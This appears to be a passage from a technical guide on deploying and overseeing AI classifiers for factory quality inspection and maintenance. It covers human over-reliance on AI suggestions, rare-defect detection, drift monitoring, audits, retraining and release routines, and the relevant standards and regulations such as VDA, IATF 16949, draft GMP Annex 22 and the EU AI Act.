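A heat map can also draw attention away from a defect. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants looked for faulty bars in pictures of moulds and always knew whether the simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment, a box also marked the supposed fault. The boxes made people faster and helped when they were in the right place. When a box marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, although individuals differed a lot.

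*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance if checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. This fits the circuit boards, where a glance at the marked spot may be enough to see that a component is missing. It also suggests that explanations are less useful when the system classifies a board as sound, because the worker has to search the whole board to check that verdict and an empty heat map offers little help.

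Over-reliance on AI suggestions can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The wrong suggestions were deliberate and unusually frequent, so these figures don't predict the error rate in a clinic or a factory. But they show that a plant cannot rely on experience alone to keep inspectors from accepting a model's wrong suggestions.

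The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A plant should expect the same if its inspectors can accept a verdict with one key but have to fill in a form to overrule it. Plants can also have inspectors decide before they see the system's verdict, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This takes more time, so it is better suited to the small share of parts that the system refers to a person than to every part.

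### Why rare defects are easy to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in simulated baggage screening quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separated two possible causes with signal detection theory, which describes a searcher by two numbers. Sensitivity, d, is how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. In the simplest version,

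share of targets found = Φ(d/2 − c), and false-alarm rate = Φ(−d/2 − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an inspector has d = 2.56. With c = 0, the inspector finds 90% of defects and wrongly rejects 10% of sound parts. If c rises to 0.8, the inspector finds only 68% of defects and rejects 2% of sound parts, although their eyesight and skill are the same.

The meta-analysis found that rarer targets strongly raised the criterion but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, and that professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, so they provide little evidence about factories where only one part in 1,000 is faulty.

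Feedback after every image made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest this happened because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there was no target. On-screen confirmation each time an inspector correctly passes a part could therefore do harm.

How often a reviewer sees a defect depends on which parts they check. In the earlier batch of 10,000 parts, with 2% miss and false-alarm rates, one in five rejected parts is faulty, so someone who rechecks rejects sees defects regularly. Only one in 9,752 passed parts is faulty, which makes defects much harder to catch for someone who samples those.

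People who recheck rejects have to deal with false alarms. A worker who returned all 248 rejected parts to the line without looking would be right about 80% of the time, but would also send on 49 faulty parts. False alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, reports that frequent ones added to clinicians' workload and disrupted their tasks. The plant should watch for inspectors whose rechecks suddenly become very fast.

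### Blind test parts and rotation

A plant can make defects less rare by mixing in known faulty parts without telling the inspector which they are. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection on the ordinary ones.

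The benefit did not extend to other targets. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and when all the extra displays contained one letter, they got no better at finding the other. In a third, 80% of the extra displays contained one letter and 20% the other. Average detection on the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. A final experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

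A factory's test parts should therefore include every important kind of defect. If they are all scratched, inspectors may get better at finding scratches but not cracks. A plant that adds only a few test parts per shift may also see less improvement than the first experiment, where the extra displays made up a sixth of the total. The experiment used letters on a screen, so its results may not apply fully to metal parts.

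Test parts also measure how well each person inspects. Many countries require airport scanners to insert fictitious guns and explosives into images of real bags. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard get more training. In a factory, an inspector who sees five test parts in each of 20 shifts and finds 80 of the 100 has a true detection rate of roughly 72% to 88%. That range is narrow enough to identify someone who needs help, but too wide to rank colleagues. Each test part needs a hidden mark or serial number so the plant can recover any that the inspector passes.

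The main alternative to inserting known cases is to have two people examine every part independently. In breast screening, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. But double inspection doubles the labour.

Rotating inspectors deals with tiredness, and the two-hour limit on continuous inspection mentioned earlier is a reasonable maximum. Rotation doesn't make defects more common, though, so a rested inspector may still expect every part to be sound. If inspectors alternate between rechecking rejects and sampling passed parts, those doing the sampling will at least have seen real defects recently.

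### Signals of drift

Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time in a running system. The plant can watch for it with several signals, from almost immediate to very slow:

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and focus | Seconds to minutes | Failing lamp, dirty or displaced lens | Says nothing about new defects |
| Distribution of scores | Hours | Any change that affects the classifier's output | Many changes are harmless |
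| Rejection rate | Hours to a day | Sudden jumps in defects or false alarms | False alarms can mask a rise in misses |
| Known parts | A shift to a day | Loss of detection for those defects | Covers only the defects in the set |
| Audits of passed parts | Weeks to months | Misses | Needs very large samples |
| Customer returns | Months | Faults that got past every check | Incomplete and late |

Brightness is easiest to track on a small grey tile fixed in the camera's view, because the parts themselves vary. For focus, software can compare each pixel p with its four neighbours:

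L = p(above) + p(below) + p(left) + p(right) − 4p.

In a sharp image, L varies a lot from pixel to pixel. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so the variance of L falls. The tile needs a printed pattern, since a plain grey surface looks the same in or out of focus.

Engineers can monitor the scores by comparing today's with those from a period when the system worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With n and m independent scores, it signals a change at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). For two days of 10,000 parts each, the limit is only 0.019, so a harmless new batch of material can easily trigger a signal. In the supply-chain study mentioned earlier, such signals were almost useless for predicting how much performance would fall. It is better to treat a signal as a reason to look at some images,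 especially those of passed parts that scored just below the threshold.

The rejection rate can stay within its normal range even when the system starts missing many more faulty parts. In the example batch, the system rejects 248 of the 10,000 parts, and random variation alone would nearly always keep the daily number between about 201 and 295. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 50%, the system catches 25 faulty parts instead of 49, and total rejections fall only to 224. Counting only the rejects that a recheck confirms as faulty is more likely to reveal the change, because 25 is below that count's usual lower limit of about 28. A fall in confirmed defects can also mean that production has improved, so the plant has to find out the cause.

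Running known parts through the system helps to settle that question. As the previous section showed, running a few per shift is a poor way to detect a gradual decline if engineers record only whether the system rejected each part. Recording the scores gives them more information. Suppose the plant runs the same 20 faulty parts every morning, and each part's score varies by 0.04 between runs (one standard deviation). If the variations are independent, the average of the 20 scores varies by only about 0.009. A fall of 0.03 in the average then stands out, even if the system still rejects all 20 parts.

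Engineers can't fit a damaged bearing every morning to test a maintenance system, but they can replay a stored recording of a fault. This checks only the software, not the sensor. They can also track the scores of machines they know to be healthy. If all the scores from one machine jump straight after a service, the sensor mounting is a likely cause, as it was with the bench grinder described earlier.

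Customer returns reveal some faults that every other check missed, but a plant can ship many faulty parts while waiting for those returns. If the miss rate in the example rose from 2% to 20%, ten faulty parts would leave the plant each day instead of one, which adds up to 540 extra faulty parts over 60 working days.

### Why rechecking rejects cannot reveal misses

Rechecking only rejected parts may not reveal that a classifier is missing more faults. Suppose inspectors recheck every reject and find 49 faulty parts and 199 sound ones on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, the line made 50 faulty parts, and the classifier missed one, which went to customers. On Tuesday, a worn tool raised the number of faulty parts to 98, and the classifier missed 49, which also went to customers.

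Rechecking rejected parts shows what share of the rejections were correct. To estimate the miss rate, people also have to check some of the parts that passed, because the rate depends on how many of those were faulty.

### A weekly audit of 300 passed parts

If a plant closely examines 300 randomly chosen passed parts each week and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed parts are defective. The formula is the same as in a capability study.

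A defective share below 1% is weak evidence that a classifier works. If only 0.5% of all parts are faulty, a broken classifier that passed every part would still meet that limit, and a weekly audit would find no defects about 22% of the time.

Audits become more useful as their results accumulate. A year of weekly audits covers 15,600 parts, and if none are defective, the upper limit falls to about 0.02%. With a prevalence of 0.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the miss rate is then at most 3.7%. But this assumes that nothing changed during the year, and ten good months could mask a classifier failure in November. Even a system with a steady miss rate of 2% would put one or two defective parts into an average year's audits, so finding one doesn't prove that anything has changed.

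Defects that auditors miss weaken the result further. If auditors find only 70% of defects, a week in which they check 300 parts and find none faulty gives a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%. They should therefore examine the part itself, with a microscope or a functional test if possible, because any glare that affected the classifier is also in the stored photograph. The plant can measure how many defects auditors find by mixing in parts known to be faulty, as long as it leaves those parts out when calculating the limit.

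The plant can find more misses by rechecking passed parts with high scores. Suppose it samples 200 parts from the 5% with the highest scores and finds four defective ones, or 2%. Missed defects in this group would then make up about 5% × 2% = 0.1% of all passed parts. If it also samples 100 parts from the remaining 95% and finds no defects, up to 3% of that group could still be defective. The first sample gives engineers useful examples, but as with selective labelling, they still need the second to find new kinds of defect.

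### What can go wrong in retraining

When monitoring shows that performance has fallen, engineers may retrain the classifier on recent images. The main difficulty is labelling them. The classifier's own classifications are the cheapest labels, but they include its mistakes. If it passes 20 of 100 hairline cracks, retraining on these labels trains it to classify those 20 cracks as sound. Labels from rechecked rejects are more reliable, but they leave out the defects the classifier missed. As with a reference lot, the plant has to add those from other sources, such as audits and customer returns.

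Retraining can also make a classifier worse at detecting defects it used to recognize, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If last month's images contain no porosity, fine-tuning on them alone can change the weights in ways that make porosity harder to detect. Mixing in all the older defect images helps prevent this, and reporting results by defect type helps reveal it. In a test of 500 images with ten cracked parts, going from ten detected cracks to four lowers overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and an improvement elsewhere can easily hide that drop.

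The old threshold may not suit a retrained model. Suppose the old model's scores for faulty parts were normally distributed, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.44, it would miss about 0.5% of faulty parts. If retraining lowers every score by 0.20, the miss rate at the same threshold rises to 27%. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold again for each version.

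### Popsicle sticks and glass bottles

*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) studied retraining on two factory systems whose performance had dropped during on-site testing. One checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks and the other checks for broken or upside-down glass bottles. Each classifier had about 1,200 labelled images for training and validation. The researchers then collected 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the systems were performing poorly.

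They wanted to retrain without asking people for new labels, so they used the classifier's own verdicts but tried to remove the unreliable ones:

1. They calibrated the classifier's scores by temperature scaling and dropped images with low confidence.
2. They described each remaining image by a list of numbers. Some came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, and the others recorded how often each range of colour values occurred.
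3. A second model, trained only on the original images, dropped any image whose numbers looked too unfamiliar.
4. They fine-tuned the classifier on what was left and checked it on a mixture of old and new images.

After the first filter, about 32% of the remaining bottle images had wrong labels, because the classifier often gave high confidence to wrong predictions. After both filters, about 15% of the remaining labels were still wrong for each product. The paper's headline figure of less than 9% is a share of all the production images, including those the filters dropped.

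The table compares the results with ordinary retraining on all the classifier's own labels. Each cell gives the F1 score on the original validation images, then on the production images:

| Version | Popsicle sticks | Glass bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2%, 45.8% | 93.3%, 76.6% |
| Retrained without filters | 91.7%, 48.8% | 80.2%, 71.4% |
| Retrained with filters | 88.0%, 59.7% | 93.8%, 79.1% |

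Retraining without filtering made the bottle classifier perform worse on both old and new images, which is good evidence against retraining a system on its own unchecked classifications. With filtering, the classifier improved slightly, by about one more correctly classified bottle in the validation images.

With this method, the score on the original popsicle-stick data fell by more than five points to 88.0%, below the 90% that the engineers required before trying a version in production. This contradicts the claim in the abstract that the method does not compromise performance on the original data. The production scores may also be optimistic, since those images include the ones used for retraining.

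The problems in production explain why retraining helped so little. A slightly damaged ink dispenser on the printer was smudging the sticks, and the original training images showed faded, incomplete or off-centre prints but no smudges. In the bottle plant, the camera's exposure did not suit the ambient light, and a new defect had appeared, an open mark in the side of the bottle. The classifier labelled this defect almost at random, so no filter could recover the correct labels. Abbassi and colleagues say that repeated retraining cycles would not teach the system such new defects either.

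They still recommend using the retrained stick classifier while the maintenance team looks for the cause, because future images will probably resemble the recent ones. But an F1 score of 59.7% is far too low for unattended inspection. Once someone repairs the printer, the images should look like the original ones again, and the old version was better on those. It seems safer to repair the printer, inspect by hand in the meantime and have people label some smudged prints.

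### Releasing a new version

A plant can limit the damage from a bad update by following the same routine every time:

1. Write down why the system needs to change, and first check whether a new lamp or a repaired machine would solve the problem.
2. Freeze the new version as a package that includes the weights, the threshold, the image-processing software and the camera settings. The resizing experiment described earlier shows why the software belongs in it.
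3. Run the package on a fixed regression set, a collection of labelled images with examples of every known defect. Examine each defect that the old version caught and the new one misses.
4. Run known parts through the real station and repeat the capability test.
5. Let both versions process the same images on the line for a time, with only the old one controlling the reject arm.
6. Switch over, keep the old package ready, and decide in advance what will trigger a return to it.

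The regression set protects against old mistakes coming back. Because engineers use it for every update, it cannot replace a final test on new parts.

Running the versions in parallel takes little inspection work, because inspectors need to examine only the parts on which the versions disagree. On all other parts, both are right or both are wrong, so the comparison is unaffected. Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of 50,000 parts, and inspectors examine those 150 without knowing which version rejected each one. They find 12 faulty parts, nine caught only by the new version and three only by the old one, so the new version missed six fewer. If both were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the plant might want to wait for more disagreements. The comparison also can't reveal faulty parts that both versions passed, which is another reason to continue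 the audits.

The plant can quickly go back to the old version if it has kept the whole package, including that version's threshold. This won't help if the real cause is a dirty lens, and it doesn't recover parts that the bad version has already passed. If the plant tests the system with known parts once a day and the system fails, up to 10,000 parts from the example line are in doubt. With four tests a day, about 2,500 are. The plant can identify which parts to hold back if it has recorded which version inspected each serial number. If it has also kept the images, it can run the old version on them and first re-examine the parts that version rejects.

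This routine requires a system that stays the same between releases. VDA Volume 5.3 excludes systems that continue learning during use, because their behaviour no longer matches what the capability study tested, which invalidates the proof. The same reasoning applies to automatic retraining during production breaks, as in the popsicle and bottle study, and to an anomaly detector whose memory grows each time an inspector dismisses a false alarm. A plant can still collect inspectors' corrections every day, as long as it stores them until the next release and tests that release before letting it control the line.

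## Standards, law and the decision to approve

The plant itself usually decides whether a classifier may inspect parts or monitor machines. Customers, auditors and, in some industries, government inspectors can demand evidence. Few factory classifiers need outside approval before use, and those that do are mostly used to protect people from machinery.

### VDA's two steps

VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), a non-binding guide for carmakers and their suppliers, describes a two-step method for this decision. In the first step, the team assesses how much a malfunction would harm the company. It rates the project as low risk (AIQM-1), moderate (AIQM-2) or high (AIQM-3) in each of seven groups, and the highest rating becomes the project's overall risk class.

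The second step is a checklist of 37 questions, from defining the task to monitoring the running system. Twelve apply to AIQM-1, 26 to AIQM-2 and all 37 to AIQM-3. The team records whether the system meets each requirement, with reasons, and explains why any question does not apply. Even an AIQM-1 project needs a defined goal, suitable data, reproducible training, a contingency plan and a check that the system performs its task. It does not need robustness tests or monitoring, although VDA recommends considering the other 25 questions.

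An unmet requirement does not automatically block the system. The company assesses the remaining risk and either accepts it or takes measures to reduce it. VDA leaves the final approval procedure to the company that uses the system.

### A trim panel and a brake casting

Suppose a supplier has two inspection systems. One looks for scratches on interior trim panels. The other looks for cracks in brake castings, which the customer has named as a special characteristic, the car industry's term for a feature that can affect safety or legal compliance. The team might rate them like this:

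| Risk group | Trim scratches | Brake cracks |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | 1 | 1, if the lawyers agree |
| Data protection | 1 | 1 |
| Bias and fairness | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Financial risk | 1 | 3 |
| Reputation | 1 | 3 |
| Product characteristics | 1 | 3 |
| **Project risk class** | **2 or 3** | **3** |

The brake system is clearly AIQM-3, because a special characteristic is enough for that class. The trim system's class depends on how transparent its model is. VDA rates a model as high risk if it is largely a black box and as moderate risk if people can partly explain it. A neural network that looks for harmless scratches could therefore be in the same class as the brake system.

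It seems better for the team to accept AIQM-3 and mark the questions that don't apply, such as those on generative AI and safety-critical data, than to argue that heat maps make the network partly explainable. That argument would remove 11 questions, including those on data versions, model monitoring and keeping test results for every version. But it is weak, because heat maps can miss part of what a detector relies on, as they did in the resizing experiment.

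The same question can require very different evidence from the two systems:

| VDA's question, shortened | Trim panels | Brake castings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data suit the task? | Scratches on every colour and surface finish | Real cracks from every mould, some confirmed by cutting the casting open |
| Are there robustness tests? | The same panels in dimmer light | The same castings in dimmer light, turned and oily |
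| Does the system fulfil its purpose? | 59 scratched panels without a miss, for a limit of 5% | 299 cracked castings without a miss, for a limit of 1% |
| Is there a contingency plan? | Inspectors take over | The line stops, and the plant holds back all castings since the last successful check |

The limits of 5% and 1% are examples, since VDA sets none. If the brake plant has only 120 cracked castings to test with and the system catches them all, the test rules out only miss rates above about 2.5%. The plant could still start using the system if it also X-rays every casting the system passes, until it has collected enough cracked castings for the full test.

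### VDA's inspection and maintenance examples

VDA's example of optical inspection is a station that checks which variant of a structural strut a worker or robot has installed. The classifier locates the strut in the image and identifies the variant. Software then checks the result against simple rules, such as that the strut must be in the expected position relative to a screw and that its size and colour must match reference values. The classifier can also classify the head, middle and connecting end of the strut separately. If the results conflict, a person checks the part or the camera takes another picture.

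These rules are good at catching a displaced camera or the wrong component. They are much less useful for faint defects, because a casting with a hairline crack still has the right size, colour and position.

VDA also warns that a confidence score is not a measured value, so plants should not use it to prove capability. They should count correct and incorrect verdicts instead, following VDA Volume 5.3. This is a reason not to rely on the methods described earlier that estimate error rates from the spread of scores.

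The maintenance example covers worn joints in assembly robots and worn or broken milling tools. VDA recommends combining the model's forecast with fixed limits, such as a maximum vibration level. A person has to confirm the output in safety-relevant applications, and the plant documents every maintenance decision.

The weak point of this example is retraining. A plant has to document a retrained model but may then use it without a new approval, whereas changing a threshold requires a test and an expert review. Yet retraining can shift every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Retraining on unchecked labels also made the glass-bottle classifier described earlier worse. VDA's stricter inspection example requires a new proof of capability if new weights affect the test result. It would be safer to apply that rule to maintenance too.

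### What IATF 16949 requires

Many carmakers require their suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, the car industry's quality-management standard. Clause 7.1.5.1.1 requires the supplier to study the variation in the results of each type of inspection system in its control plan, the document that lists the checks for a product. Levinson (2021), in *Measurement Systems Analysis for Attributes, Part 1*, points out that this requirement also covers inspection systems that don't return a number. A camera station that returns only "sound" or "faulty" therefore needs a study.

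The standard also requires suppliers to test error-proofing devices with real or simulated failures, and to have a plan for when a device fails. Suppliers must identify and control any challenge parts they use for these tests, such as the known faulty parts that a plant feeds into its inspection station each shift.

IATF 16949 does not set a maximum miss rate for a camera station. An auditor can check that the supplier did the study and acted on it, but the customer and supplier have to agree on what result is good enough.

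### Medicines

Medicine makers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which government inspectors check. Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's GMP guidelines, covers AI. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft between July and October 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and had not been finalised by 4 November 2026. In its June minutes, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected publication in early 2027.

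PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a classifier that rejects vials containing foreign particles. These models must be static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A classifier may still return a probability, as long as it returns the same one each time for the same image.

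The draft also says that plants should not use generative AI, including large language models, for these critical tasks. This would rule out a chat model that writes a verdict on each vial. The final text may be less strict, because EMA is reassessing this restriction, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. ISPE, a professional association of pharmaceutical engineers, has asked for a change to the limit on model types and objects that prescribing how to do the work could discourage newer and better methods.

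Several of the draft's requirements would affect how a plant tests an inspection classifier:

- An expert on the process sets the acceptance limits and approves them before the test.
- The limits must be at least as strict as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- The test data covers all common and rare variations, with enough examples in each subgroup, such as each type and severity of defect.
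- Objects in the final test must not be ones that the team used for training or validation, unless the features are independent.
- Developers must not have access to the test data. If a small organization can't avoid this, anyone who may have had access works on the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

The second requirement means that a plant has to measure its inspectors' performance before replacing them. This is a good rule, but it can lead to a lenient limit. The inspectors in See's study missed 15% of defective parts, and a system that did the same would meet a limit based on their average. Setting a limit for each type of defect, which the draft allows, prevents good results on crooked labels from hiding poor ones on cracked glass.

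A plant may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's performance as in any manual process. Checking individual results may not be enough, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari shows with an example in Pharmaceutical Online. A client used a text classifier to grade the risk of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each grade. Months later, a comparison by site showed that the classifier had graded every incident at a packaging site as medium or low risk. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low grades when words such as "sterile" were missing. An image classifier could fail in the same way on a new production line.

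The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed its guidance on computer software assurance in September 2025. It covers software that medical-device makers use in production and quality management, so it does not directly apply to medicines. The maker identifies what the software is for and assesses whether a failure could foreseeably endanger patients. If so, the software needs more rigorous testing. Otherwise, informal tests and a short record may be enough.

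### When EU law treats a classifier as a safety component

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A classifier can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by one of the product laws listed in the Act and needs an assessment by an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

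Much product inspection therefore falls outside the high-risk class. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI that a plant uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimization or automation is not a safety component. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety. The table shows how the rules probably apply to some typical systems:

| System | Likely position |
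|---|---|
| Camera that rejects scratched trim panels | Not high-risk, because it checks only appearance |
| Classifier that advises when to replace a cutting tool | Not high-risk, if a late replacement only spoils parts |
| Camera that stops a press when a hand is in the way | Safety component of a machine |
| Camera that looks for cracks in brake castings | Probably not high-risk, but the plant needs legal advice |
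| Heat camera that protects equipment in an electricity network | May be high-risk under a separate list of uses |

A crack missed by the brake camera could kill someone, so the exclusion for quality control does not cover the camera. It probably still falls outside the high-risk class because it stays in the factory and is not a component of the car. The plant's responsibility for a defective brake does not depend on this classification.

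Maintenance systems can also be hard to categorize. The definition includes the safety of property, and a missed bearing fault can wreck a gearbox without hurting anyone. The category also depends on the provider's stated purpose. If a plant buys a classifier meant for planning repairs and uses it to protect workers, the plant changes that purpose and may take on the provider's legal duties.

The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for AI in machinery, and the Commission must now add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

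The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and its new AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The IoT M2M Council points out in *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* that the regulation also covers software that acts as a safety component. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an outside assessment. That wording is a better fit for a system that keeps learning than for one whose model is frozen, but freezing the model may not remove the need for an assessment.

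The AI Act's duties for other high-risk systems in products also start on 2 August 2028. Its duties for the separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in electricity supply, start on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only after a significant change to their design. A manufacturer that retrains such a system after that date will have to decide whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

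Some duties apply whatever the risk class. For example, companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the European Union no longer expects them to ensure that it is sufficient.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety concerns equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that stops a press. The main general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 2, a protective device that rarely has to act may fail dangerously 0.1% to 1% of the times it is needed.

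These figures are for random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. A classifier's misses tend to repeat, so they are more like design faults. The standard controls design faults by governing how engineers specify, write and check the software, but this approach works badly for a rule that a network learned from images.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers guidance on this problem but no binding requirements. It sorts AI into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no known methods are sufficient. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, then began work on a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI inside road vehicles, such as obstacle detectors, but not factory cameras that inspect vehicle parts such as brakes.

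The simplest solution is often to keep the classifier out of the safety function. A conventional temperature switch can stop an overheating motor, while the classifier gives an earlier warning. Engineers should connect the two so that the classifier can also stop the motor but can never override the switch.

### A safety case for missed cracks

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and the argument connecting the two. It shows how the conclusion would be affected if one piece of evidence were wrong, which a checklist does not.

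For the brake camera, the main claim could be that fewer than ten cracked castings per million leave the station. A hypothetical plant might support it as follows:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.1% of castings that reach the camera are cracked | X-rays of 10,000 random castings found four cracked ones, which gives an upper limit of about 0.09% |
| The camera station misses fewer than 1% of cracked castings | It rejected all 299 in the capability test |
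| The cracks in that test are like those in production | Inspectors found all 299 castings on the line over two years |
| Conditions stay within the tested range | Lighting records and known castings every shift |
| Every rejected casting leaves the line | A second count at the reject bin |

Multiplying the first two limits gives a limit on missed cracks. If at most 0.1% of castings are cracked and the station misses at most 1% of those, at most 0.001% of all castings, or ten per million, are missed cracks. Each limit has a confidence of 95%, so the chance that both calculations give a valid limit is at least 90%. The result holds in production only if the other three claims are also true.

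The weakest claim is that the test cracks are like those in production. Inspectors found all the test cracks, so the test includes none that inspectors can't see. If 5% of production cracks are invisible to inspectors and the camera misses them all, its total miss rate is about 6% even if it misses only 1% of the others. Then 60 cracked castings per million could get through instead of ten. Testing 2,995 castings with cracks that inspectors can see would not help much, since about 51 per million could still get through.

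X-rays of random castings are better evidence because they don't depend on what inspectors can see, but four cracks are far too few to show that unfamiliar cracks make up less than 1% of the total. That would take 299 cracks from such a sample, all of them familiar. At four per 10,000 castings, the plant would have to X-ray about 750,000. A more practical option would be to make a weaker claim, or to keep a second inspection that does not depend on what is visible at the surface.

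### Good paperwork and poor performance

A plant can complete all this documentation and still approve a poor classifier, because none of VDA's 37 questions sets a maximum miss rate. A supplier could choose a target miss rate of 10%, document its data, training and staff roles perfectly, and approve a system that passes one in ten cracked castings.

One reply is that a general standard can't set a single figure, because a miss rate that is acceptable for scratches may be unacceptable for brake defects. Another is that a test result means little without records of how the team obtained it. For example, nobody could tell from the perfect bearing scores described earlier that the test had included bearings from the training set.

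These replies justify keeping the records, but not approving a system on records alone. The draft Annex 22 handles this better than VDA's checklist because it ties the acceptance limits to the performance of the process that the model replaces. A car plant can get a similar benefit by requiring a capability study and putting the main results on the first page of the file: the number of different faulty parts in the test, where they came from, how many the system missed, and which version of the system inspected them. If any of these is missing, the person responsible should not sign the approval.
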